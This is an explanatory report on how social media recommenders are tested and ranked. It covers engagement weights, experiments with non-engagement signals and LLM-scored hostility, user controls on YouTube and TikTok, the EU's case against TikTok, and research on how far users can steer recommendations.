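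Detecting a small effect requires a large test. To detect a rise in the click rate from 11% to 12% with 80% probability, a team needs about 16,000 users per group, if each user counts once. Detecting a rise to only 11.1% takes about 1.6 million per group. When the two versions are similar, the team can get a more precise estimate from the same data. If both versions would show the same item nine times out of ten, only the remaining tenth of cases can produce a difference, but all the cases add noise. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) reports that applying inverse-probability weights to the test data can substantially reduce the error in such tests.

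Even a large test can give a precise but misleading estimate of a launch's effect, because the test covers some of the users for two weeks, while the launch is permanent and reaches everyone. People may click on a new feed because it is new. Suppose a change has a lasting effect of 2% on clicks, plus a novelty effect of 8% that halves every week. The test shows 10% in the first week and 6% in the second, an average of 8%, which is four times the lasting effect. Plotting the effect by week would reveal the decline. A test can also underestimate the lasting effect if regular users need time to get used to the change. Looking at new users separately helps, since they have no old version to compare the new one with.

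Users also affect each other. Suppose a new ranking makes people comment 6% more because of what is in their own feeds, and up to 4% more because their friends are commenting. The second effect is proportional to the share of their friends who have the new ranking. Launching to everyone would raise comments by 10%. In a test on a random half of users, both groups have about half their friends on the new ranking, so both gain 2% from friends and the measured difference is only 6%. A larger random sample would not correct this underestimate. The team can instead randomly assign whole groups of friends, so that everyone in a group gets the same ranking. If 90% of a user's friends are in the same group, the measured difference rises to 9.6%, but the result is less precise because there are far fewer groups than users.

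Some effects of a ranking change appear late. Curmei models social networks in which a recommender suggests new connections. One suggested connection introduces a person to others, which can lead to more connections without further suggestions. A short test would count the first connection but miss the later ones.

Creators have little reason to adapt to a small test, but after a full launch they may change what they make, for example by ending every post with a question to attract replies. Krauth's thesis proposes predicting such responses before launch by calculating what creators would make if each wanted as much exposure as possible, given what the others make. In that model, creators cluster on content with broad appeal when the recommender explores more. Adding randomness to weaken the feedback loop between recommender and user could therefore make the content creators produce more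 uniform, and a small test would miss this effect.

Finally, some outcomes take months to appear. Suppose 2% of users quit the platform each month, and a new ranking raises this to 2.2%. After two weeks, about 1% of users with the old ranking and 1.1% with the new one have left, and the team would need roughly 160,000 users per group to detect the difference reliably. After a year, the figures are 21.5% and 23.4%, and fewer than 8,000 users per group would be enough. If the new ranking takes three months to annoy users enough that they leave, a two-week test of any size will miss the effect.

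A company can keep a random 1% of users on the old version for a year after launch. Comparing them with other users shows slow effects on individuals and whether early gains last. The comparison cannot measure the full effect of the launch, because the held-back users see posts from creators who have already adapted to the new ranking and talk to friends who have the new feed.

### Matching the method to the decision

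The choice of forecasting method depends on how much the new ranking differs from what is in the log, who will respond to the change, and how long they will take to respond.

| Decision | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among fifty reply weights close to the current one | Reweighting, then an A/B test of the best few | Past feeds with some randomness already contain most of what users would see |
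| Adding a kind of item the platform has never shown | A small A/B test | The log holds no reactions to it |
| Training the recommender to maximise engagement over months | Simulation to reject bad designs, then a year-long comparison group | Tastes may change slowly, and no past data come from such a system |
| Showing people more of their friends' comments | A test that assigns groups of friends together | Friends pass the effect on to each other |
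| Changing which creators get the most reach | A full launch in one country or language first | Local creators then have a reason to adapt |

The team should also ask whether it could reverse the effects of the change. If a new reply weight lowers satisfaction, restoring the old weight will probably fix most of the problem, so a rough forecast and a short test are enough. A change that might drive away creators or strengthen a harmful habit needs a longer and more cautious trial, because restoring the old formula may not bring the creators back or end the habit.

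## Changing what the recommender optimises

A team that can forecast the effect of a ranking change still has to decide what to optimise. Most large platforms optimise mainly for engagement. Some have added other targets, and outside researchers have recently tested several such targets on live feeds without the platforms' help.

### Why platforms rank by engagement

Engagement data are plentiful and arrive immediately. Someone who scrolls past 150 posts in a day leaves 150 records of whether they reacted, while a survey might get one answer a month from the same person. Engagement also brings in revenue, because people who stay longer see more advertisements. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) finds strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back. The paper came out of a workshop with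 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms, and also draws on leaked company documents.

Ranking by engagement treats a reaction as a sign that the user wanted to see the post. Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are what people choose, and stated preferences, which are what they say they want. The two differ when people react to things they would rather not have seen. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that users rated the most widely seen posts "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more often.

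### Facebook's bet on conversation

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, especially between friends and family. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported from leaked internal documents that Facebook had given a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a substantial comment 30. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a substantial comment would therefore get 0.1 points from the like and 0.3 from the comment, so a few more comments can raise a post's score more than many more likes.

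Facebook's researchers reported that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now brought them more reach. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. The company replied that any algorithm risks promoting some objectionable content, and that it had a team to find and reduce such exploitation. It also said that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing long before Facebook existed.

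Facebook's tests on users showed almost no comparable effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2018 the change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group kept on the old one for six months. These results don't contradict the researchers' warnings, because the group on the old ranking also saw posts from parties and publishers that had already adapted to the new one.

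The evidence about the parties is weaker than evidence from a controlled test, because it rests on what their staff told Facebook, and parties may have had other reasons to become more negative. But Facebook took it seriously enough to reverse part of the change in 2021, when it stopped using the likelihood that people would comment on or share a political post as a reason to promote it.

### A feed ranked by what people say they want

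Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of ranking tweets for the same users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the top ten tweets from each person's engagement-based feed. The researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

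The table gives the difference between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
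| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that a random tweet from the engagement-based feed was angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. By the same calculation, readers would want to see the engagement-based tweet more than the chronological one about 52% of the time. Engagement ranking therefore made the feed clearly angrier but barely more satisfying to readers, and the political tweets it selected satisfied them less than those in the chronological feed.

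Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the answers. They gave each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader did not want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based one.

One drawback is that ranking tweets by what readers say they want could reinforce what they already believe. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing people fewer tweets from the other side. The feed also showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side, apparently because people reject insults aimed at themselves more readily than insults aimed at their opponents.

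A small change to the scoring avoided much of this. Tweets could get only three possible scores, so many tied, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they broke them in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, the feed contained much less of it and did not show people more from their own side than the other two feeds did. A platform would have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, and could perhaps find civil posts by opponents that people would welcome. The experiment also covered only a single moment, so it can't show how people would react after months with such a feed, or what people posting would write for it.

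### Four signals to add to the score

The simplest way to use another target is to add a term to the ranking score.

| Signal | What the model estimates | Differs between viewers? |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | Whether this user would call the post worth their time | Yes |
| Quality | Whether the post is, say, clickbait or comes from a trusted source | No |
| Approval across groups | Whether people who usually disagree would both value it | Usually not |
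| Judgement of the content | How much curiosity, reasoning or contempt the text contains | No |

Posts A and B from the earlier example score 0.20 and 0.30 on engagement. Suppose a model predicts a 60% chance that the user would call A worth their time and a 30% chance for B. If that prediction has weight *w*, A's total score is 0.20 + 0.6*w* and B's is 0.30 + 0.3*w*, so A ranks higher when *w* is above one third. Someone has to choose *w*, as with the weights on engagement.

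Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used survey predictions. Their main advantage is that the platform picks whom to ask, so the most active users don't dominate the data. But the predictions can be inaccurate, which is their main weakness. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Ranking by predictions this weak would raise satisfaction roughly a fifth as much as ranking by people's real answers, which is what Milli and colleagues did. Answers also depend on the question's wording. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that most answers are favourable, and people answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" Even so, when Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political content in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation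 fell by 12%.

Ranking posts by approval across groups, often called bridging, can produce a different order from ranking them by average approval. Suppose 40% of one political side and 5% of the other like post C, while 20% of each side like post D. If the sides are equally large, C has the higher average, 22.5% against 20%. Multiplying the two shares instead gives C 0.02 and D 0.04, so D ranks first. Twitter used a version of this idea to choose which fact-checking notes to display, and its researchers found that readers rated the chosen notes as more helpful. In a 2020 Facebook study, comments that people of different politics approved of had less bullying and more respectful language.

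A model that scores the content of a post does not need user reactions, so it can rank posts that nobody has seen yet. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) reports that moving constructive and curious comments up made readers see the discussion as more respectful, trustworthy and interesting. The moderation models described earlier also judge content when they apply a written policy, but here the score changes only the order of posts that are all allowed to stay.

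### Short-term losses and later gains

Companies hesitate to use such signals because they expect to lose engagement, and at first they often do. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases where the effect later reversed. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality signals from the feeds of a random group of users, mainly the demotions of clickbait and of pages built to carry advertisements. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active.

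A company that relied on a two-week test would have drawn the wrong conclusion both times. This is one reason changing the ranking formula may not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four places where a company can pursue a target: company-wide goals, team goals measured over six to twelve months, tests that decide whether to launch a feature, and the ranking formula. If a team adds a quality signal to the formula but features still pass launch tests by increasing clicks, later launches will probably gradually reduce the signal's effect.

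The two cases don't show that every quality signal improves retention. Clickbait disappoints people soon after they click, which gives them a reason to leave, whereas hostile posts may hold their attention for years. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models predicted long-term use, but the paper found no clear public evidence for this. Workshop participants also agreed that reactions which take effort, such as long comments, tend to predict future use better than likes do. Facebook's 2018 points system also favoured reactions that take effort, so a signal can be good for retention and still reward quarrels.

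### Using an LLM to score hostility

Researchers can now re-rank a live feed without the platform's cooperation. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments, describes a browser extension that captures the feed and changes it before it appears on the screen.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 under a new title. An LLM checked political posts for eight attitudes, including contempt for the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four. About a tenth of the posts in participants' feeds met this threshold.

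The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans, and the re-ranking began after three days. The extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group, which cut exposure by 91% compared with a control group. It added hostile posts that matched the reader's politics for another group, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100.

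| Change to the feed | Participants, including controls | Effect on warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals come close to zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the two changes moved feelings in opposite directions, as the hypothesis predicted, so chance is a less likely explanation. It also seems unlikely that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they had noticed no impact on their experience. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the researchers found no effect on emotions in the survey afterwards.

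Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and suggest that platforms could adopt the method without losing much engagement. The sample is too small to establish that. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, against 0.74%. These differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, the method reduced likes by 16% and reposts by 38%, which most companies would consider a substantial loss.

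### Five rankers over six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test on three platforms at once. They held a competition for researchers to propose rankers that might improve relations between people, then tested three winners and two rankers they chose themselves. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of the five rankers, or no change, to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans.

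| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation index (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
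| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an LLM expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from credible news sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

The index combines feelings about each party with comfort at having friends from the opposing party. The average effect corresponds to narrowing the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Part of this came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, so their 2.11 points and these 1.5 points measure slightly different things.

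An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is very small. A simple comparison would need about 22,000 people per group to detect it reliably. Stray and colleagues improved their chances of detecting it by comparing each person with their own earlier answers, but only 3,739 people completed the last survey. The direction of the effect is credible because the estimates for all five rankers were on the same side of zero, but the order of the five by effect size is not. The researchers say they could not distinguish the two bridging rankers statistically.

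People spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X suggests that its ranking was not maximising viewing time, so a company may be able to make its feed healthier without losing engagement. The extension worked only on computers, though, and people may have moved some of their viewing to or from their phones.

The rankers also worsened users' experiences on the platforms by 0.038 standard deviations on a combined measure, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. News is often unpleasant, and these two rankers may have displaced posts that people valued. The ranker that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones did not significantly worsen users' experiences, which makes it the better candidate for a platform to try. None of the rankers significantly changed well-being, knowledge of the news or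 support for political violence.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, since the change would also reach phones and give creators a reason to write more constructively. That is plausible, but Facebook also expected its 2018 change to bring people together, and creators' responses caused the problems.

### What X's code leaves adjustable

X's published code shows which of these controls an engagement-based ranker has. In 2023 Twitter published its weights separately from the code. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* reports that the first version gave a repost a weight of 1, a reply 27 and a reply that the post's author answers 75. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives 13.5 for a reply. Both figures could be right, because the company updated the file soon after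 the release, as Arvind Narayanan observed in his commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A report had a weight of −369, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X withheld the weights in 2025 but published the ones it was using on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives an informal reading of them, in which the weight on a report has shrunk in size to −234 and the weight on copying a post's link is 20, 40 times that of a like. The weight on replies has fallen to 5, though this doesn't necessarily mean that X cares less about them, since the weights also depend on how rare each reaction is.

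A new term in the August code adds 0.004 to a post's score for each second the user is expected to spend on it. This goes against advice that X had received. Narayanan had welcomed the apparent absence of any such prediction, because people can't help staring at trashy content they would never share. At that rate, 12.5 expected seconds count as much as a 10% chance of a like, though *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.

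In 2023, X's system had hundreds of hand-made features, according to helloai in *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. It now relies far more on learning, but it has more parts to adjust on the output side. The scoring formula combined ten predicted reactions in 2023 and about sixty in August 2026. After adding them up, the software makes further adjustments that engineers can tune. For example, it can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th place in the feed, and a setting of 0.65 controls how far it favours high scores over variety.

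Engineers have lost some control over the model's inputs. In 2023, if they suspected that a hand-made feature had too much influence, they could remove it and retrain the model. A model that works directly from users' histories has no such feature to remove, so they have to change the training data or correct the results afterwards. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a commentary from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that X could acquire a political slant without anyone programming one, because its model has learned that anger gets reactions. This doesn't prove that X has such a slant, but it explains why publishing the weights can't rule one out.

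The output levers can still have a large effect. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August 2026 that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. X raised the weight on replies for friends instead of lowering it for everyone. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes his claim that this cut ragebait tenfold. Bier called the change a 15-fold boost, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* interprets the code as adding 15 to the usual weight of 5, a fourfold increase, for original posts by people who follow the viewer and are followed back.

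With X's weights for likes and replies, post A from the earlier example scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.15, and the more provocative post B scores 0.275. If A comes from a friend and B from a stranger, A's score rises to 0.45 and it ranks above B. X has published no data to support the tenfold figure, and a quarrel between friends would get the same boost. The change still shows that a company can alter the tone of a feed using only predicted engagement, if it distinguishes between the people who are engaging.

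### Will people game any new target?

People adapt to whatever a platform rewards, so one objection to replacing engagement is that they would only switch to new tricks. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a platform promotes curious comments, someone can add "I'd love to hear other views" to an insult. If an LLM scores the text, a spammer can use a similar LLM to rewrite a post until it passes.

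Engagement is already heavily gamed, however, so a new target could be an improvement even if it can be gamed too. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators abroad, mostly in Kosovo and North Macedonia, ran a substantial share of its most popular pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native Americans. They mainly copied material that had already drawn a lot of engagement. Between 60% and 80% of the most-viewed posts that Facebook listed in 2021 and 2022 failed basic quality checks, for instance because the account was anonymous or the content was copied.

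Some targets are also harder to fake than others. A misleading headline can win a click but is less likely to keep someone watching. When YouTube began to reward watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell at first, but more people kept using the site in the long run. Survey answers are hard to fake directly because the platform chooses whom to ask, although a creator may still learn what makes the model predict good answers. Faking approval across groups takes more work than faking it within one, because the manipulator needs convincing accounts on both sides of a divide. A score based only on the text is probably the easiest to manipulate, since the author controls every word.

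Users sometimes report or block posts to hurt an opponent's reach, so some companies cap how much such signals can count and give less weight to users with a record of misusing them. Narayanan accepts that publishing code may help manipulators, but argues that platforms can detect gaming and make their algorithms more resistant to it, so the risk is no argument against transparency in principle. He adds that this is harder for a company that has let many of its engineers go, as Twitter had.

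Adaptation can also be what a platform wants. If creators respond to a new ranking by explaining their views more carefully, they raise their scores and improve the feed. The outcome depends on whether the easiest way to raise the score is also good for readers. In 2018, the easiest way to get comments was to provoke people. With a score for constructive language, it may be to add a polite phrase, which does less harm than provocation but little good.

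The company can also game its own target. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different survey wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a demotion it already wanted. According to former employees, Facebook chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Matching a survey to an established measure is reasonable, but the company can't present the answers as independent proof that users support the demotion.

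A team can check for gaming by keeping one measure out of the ranking. For example, a team that promotes posts with a high score for constructiveness could ask a random sample of users every month whether what they saw was worth their time. If the average score rises by 20% over a year and the answers don't improve, authors have probably learned to raise their scores without writing better posts. The team should then read a sample of the posts that gained most and retrain the model on any tricks they reveal. If the survey answers were added to the ranking formula, authors would have a reason to chase them too, and the team would need another measure to check against.

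## Giving users controls that change their feed

User controls let each person adjust their own feed, whereas a change to the company's ranking formula applies to everyone. Most large platforms offer several such controls. Some have much less effect than users would expect from their labels, because the system weighs them against everything else it has recorded about the user.

### Where each control enters the system

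The details differ between platforms, but the common controls usually work as follows.

| Control | Where it acts | What can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Block, mute, "don't recommend this channel" | A filter removes matching items | Other accounts that post the same kind of thing |
| "Not interested", dislike | The model gets one more reaction to learn from | Everything else the user watches and likes |
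| Topic settings | The ranking score of items on that topic goes up or down | Items with a missing or wrong topic label |
| Clearing the history, resetting the feed | The system loses the record it used to find and rank items | Whatever the user watches next |
| Chronological or other non-personalised feed | A different rule replaces the learned ranking | An app that opens on the personalised feed |
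| Instructions in plain language | An LLM reads them as part of a description of the user | The rest of the description, and gaps in what the LLM knows about each item |

Nothing later in the system can override a filter on an account, but a user's own viewing can outweigh her presses of "not interested". Suppose each dieting video that a user watches to the end adds 1 point to her interest in dieting, and each press of "not interested" subtracts 4. In one evening she gets 20 dieting videos, presses the button on two of them and watches 12 to the end. Her score changes by 12 − 8 = +4, so the system will show her more dieting videos even though she twice asked for fewer. Each press would have to subtract more than 6 points to outweigh her viewing. The data will nearly always contain far more viewing than presses, because a user has to decide to press a button, while a video that starts by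 itself adds viewing time unless she leaves.

### Two tests of YouTube's buttons

*Does This Button Work?* (Mozilla Foundation, 2022) reports a large randomised test of such buttons, using data from 22,722 volunteers. They installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. When a volunteer pressed the button, the extension sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the group, or no signal for the control group. Mozilla then compared, across the groups, how often YouTube later recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

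| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

People whose button sent "not interested" feedback still got 89 unwanted videos for every 100 that the control group got. Blocking a channel worked best, but it stopped fewer than half of the unwanted videos because other channels cover the same subjects. YouTube replied that it does not intend its controls to block whole topics or viewpoints, since that could create echo chambers.

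Liu, Wu and Resnick reached a very different result a year later in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Their automated accounts watched many videos on one topic, then tried to get rid of it by using a single control repeatedly. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's videos from the home page on average. The two studies measured success differently, but the accounts' behaviour probably explains much of the gap. They did little besides press the button, while Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube as normal. The button can evidently change a feed if a user is persistent and stops watching the topic, which is hard for someone who is drawn to it.

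### The European Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission describes a feedback loop in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. It calls the result a "rabbit hole" and considers it harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender.

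The investigators chose to examine videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as the "what I eat in a day" trend, so the case concerns harm from the sequence of videos rather than from any single one.

According to the technology law society SCL, the Commission believes that TikTok did not properly assess how its recommender could draw people into such sequences, and that its safeguards don't work. The Commission says that TikTok's measures to diversify the feed don't sufficiently reduce how often users see similar videos. It also says that the "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's stated wish to see less of something. Officials went further when they briefed journalists, saying that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. If they are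 right, the button gives users little control because its effects don't last.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines what TikTok's 2025 risk assessment discloses about dispersion, the company's name for its diversification technique. TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing can harm well-being even when every video follows the rules, and says its models avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. It doesn't disclose how much repetition the models allow, so even a weak rule could fit its description. If the rule only barred two dieting videos in a row, a user who watched 200 videos in an evening could still get 100 about dieting.

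TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, but Isola points out that the evidence for this rating doesn't show whether the dispersion safeguard works. It includes the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion deals with videos that break no rules. TikTok also measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, which doesn't measure whether their feeds changed.

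TikTok has been able to measure this. Martin recounts Bloomberg's reporting on an internal TikTok review, which found that the company had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A control group is the right way to test a safeguard, but this one included many millions of people, far more than the test needed, and left them without a protection against serious harm.

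The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Ignoring viewing time would remove the signal that most strongly counteracts the "not interested" button. It would also remove most of what TikTok knows about people who watch without ever liking anything, and the loop could continue through likes, which the Commission also names as a cause. TikTok could try ignoring viewing time only for topics that a user has rejected. In the example above, the user's score would fall by 8 instead of rising by 4, and TikTok could still use viewing time for all other topics.

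It is too early to judge how strong the Commission's evidence is. Officials said they had obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. In a statement quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, TikTok called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

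TikTok can now inspect the case file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026) notes that this is the fifth time the Commission has accused TikTok of breaking the Act, and that it has not yet fined the company. One of the earlier disputes, over advertising transparency, ended in December 2025 with binding commitments from TikTok, according to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*. In September the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would forbid platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired that rule.

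### Items that no user can reach

Even a user who tries every available control may be unable to get certain items recommended. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2020) calls an item reachable for a user if some action open to that user would bring it into their recommendations.

Some recommenders represent each user and each item as a list of numbers. They often score an item for a user by multiplying each of the user's numbers by the item's matching number and adding the results. Suppose a film service uses only two numbers in each list, one for romance and one for comedy, and shows each user the film with the highest score.

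| Film | Romance, comedy | Score for a user at (1, 0) | Score for a user at (1, 1) | Score for a user at (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a romance | (1, 0) | **1** | **1** | −1 |
| B, a comedy | (0, 1) | 0 | **1** | −1 |
| C, a grim war film | (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 | **2** |
| D, a romantic comedy | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

A and B both score higher than D even for the user at (1, 1), who likes romance and comedy equally and would seem to be D's ideal audience. D doesn't rank first for any other user either, because its numbers are a weighted average of the other three films' numbers (about 47% A, 47% B and 7% C). For every possible user, D's score is therefore the same weighted average of the other films' scores, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Liking films, disliking them or clearing history can't put D at the top, because these actions only change the user's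 pair of numbers.

The service could make D reachable by showing two films instead of one. A user at (1, 0.5) would then see A, with a score of 1, and D, with 0.6. D would also become reachable if its numbers were (0.6, 0.6), since it would score 1.2 for the user at (1, 1). Models of this type often keep an item's numbers close to zero when few people have rated it, because there is little data to move them during training. Obscure items are therefore more likely than popular ones to be unreachable, like D.

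Whether a user can reach an item also depends on the actions open to her. Suppose a user starts at (1, 0), and each comedy she watches adds 0.1 to her second number. B overtakes A once that number passes 1, which takes 11 comedies. If she can search for comedies, she can reach B. If she can only watch what the service recommends, she can't reach B, because the service shows her A every time and she never gets to watch a comedy.

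Reachability is a weak test because it requires only that some sequence of actions would work, even if no user would find it or have the patience to complete it. It is still useful because a company can look for unreachable items before launch, without data on how users behave.

### How far clicking can steer a recommender

*Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2026) tests how much users can change their recommendations just by choosing what to click. In its framework, CtrlBench-Rec, LLM-driven agents use a recommender whose workings they can't see. They try to do three things: bring up as many items as possible from a target set, such as a film genre; shift the recommendations towards a chosen mix of interests; and get recommendations of less popular items.

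The researchers began with 100 agents, grouped those that behaved alike and merged each group's experience, which left 26 trained agents. They compared these with groups of 26 and 100 agents that clicked at random. The table shows the share of target items found after 20 rounds on MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings.

| Recommender | 26 random agents | 26 trained agents | 100 random agents |
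|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 2.9% | 3.7% | 7.5% |
| SASRec | 6.6% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| TwHIN-BERT | 7.2% | 12.1% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 10.1% | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| BGE | 23.4% | 27.4% | 43.3% |

Training helped with every recommender. The paper also claims that its 26 agents outperformed the 100 random ones, but on these figures the larger group found more targets in all five cases, though it took more clicks. The choice of recommender mattered much more than the skill of the agents. Random clicking on BGE found six times as many targets as trained clicking on NARM, so the people who choose the model largely determine how much control its users have.

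The trained agents had trouble steering the feed toward rarely seen items. They found 6.8% of the 44 film noir films, or about three. They found a similar share of the 471 romance films, 6.4%, but that is about 30 films, enough to last most romance fans for months. The low percentage for a large genre is therefore less worrying than the paper suggests. When the researchers extended the test to 200 rounds, the best method levelled off at about 55% of the targets. This doesn't prove that the rest were unreachable in Dean, Rich and Recht's sense, since a better strategy might have found some of them. When the task was to find less popular items, the trained agents led early on, but after 40 rounds every method was still finding few of them.

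The agents had more success changing an established interest. When an agent's strong preference conflicted with the target, the recommendations changed little at first, then shifted decisively around the ninth round. A person could manage nine rounds of deliberate clicking, but might also click on things out of habit, which the agents never did. The agents also had no "not interested" button or topic settings, so the results apply only to steering through behaviour.

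### Asking in plain language

An LLM might let users write down what they want, which may be quicker than showing it through clicks. In early 2026 Meta's social network Threads introduced Dear Algo, which lets a user post a request to see more or less of something and changes their feed for three days.

In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested whether a film recommender can act correctly on such requests. They had an LLM write a short description of each user's taste from 50 films the person had rated. They then edited the description, for example by adding that the user does not want to see mystery films, and had the system rank 100 films, half of which fitted the request, before and after the edit. The requests covered 19 genres and 75 sensitive subjects that some viewers prefer to avoid, such as the death of a dog, with ten users for each.

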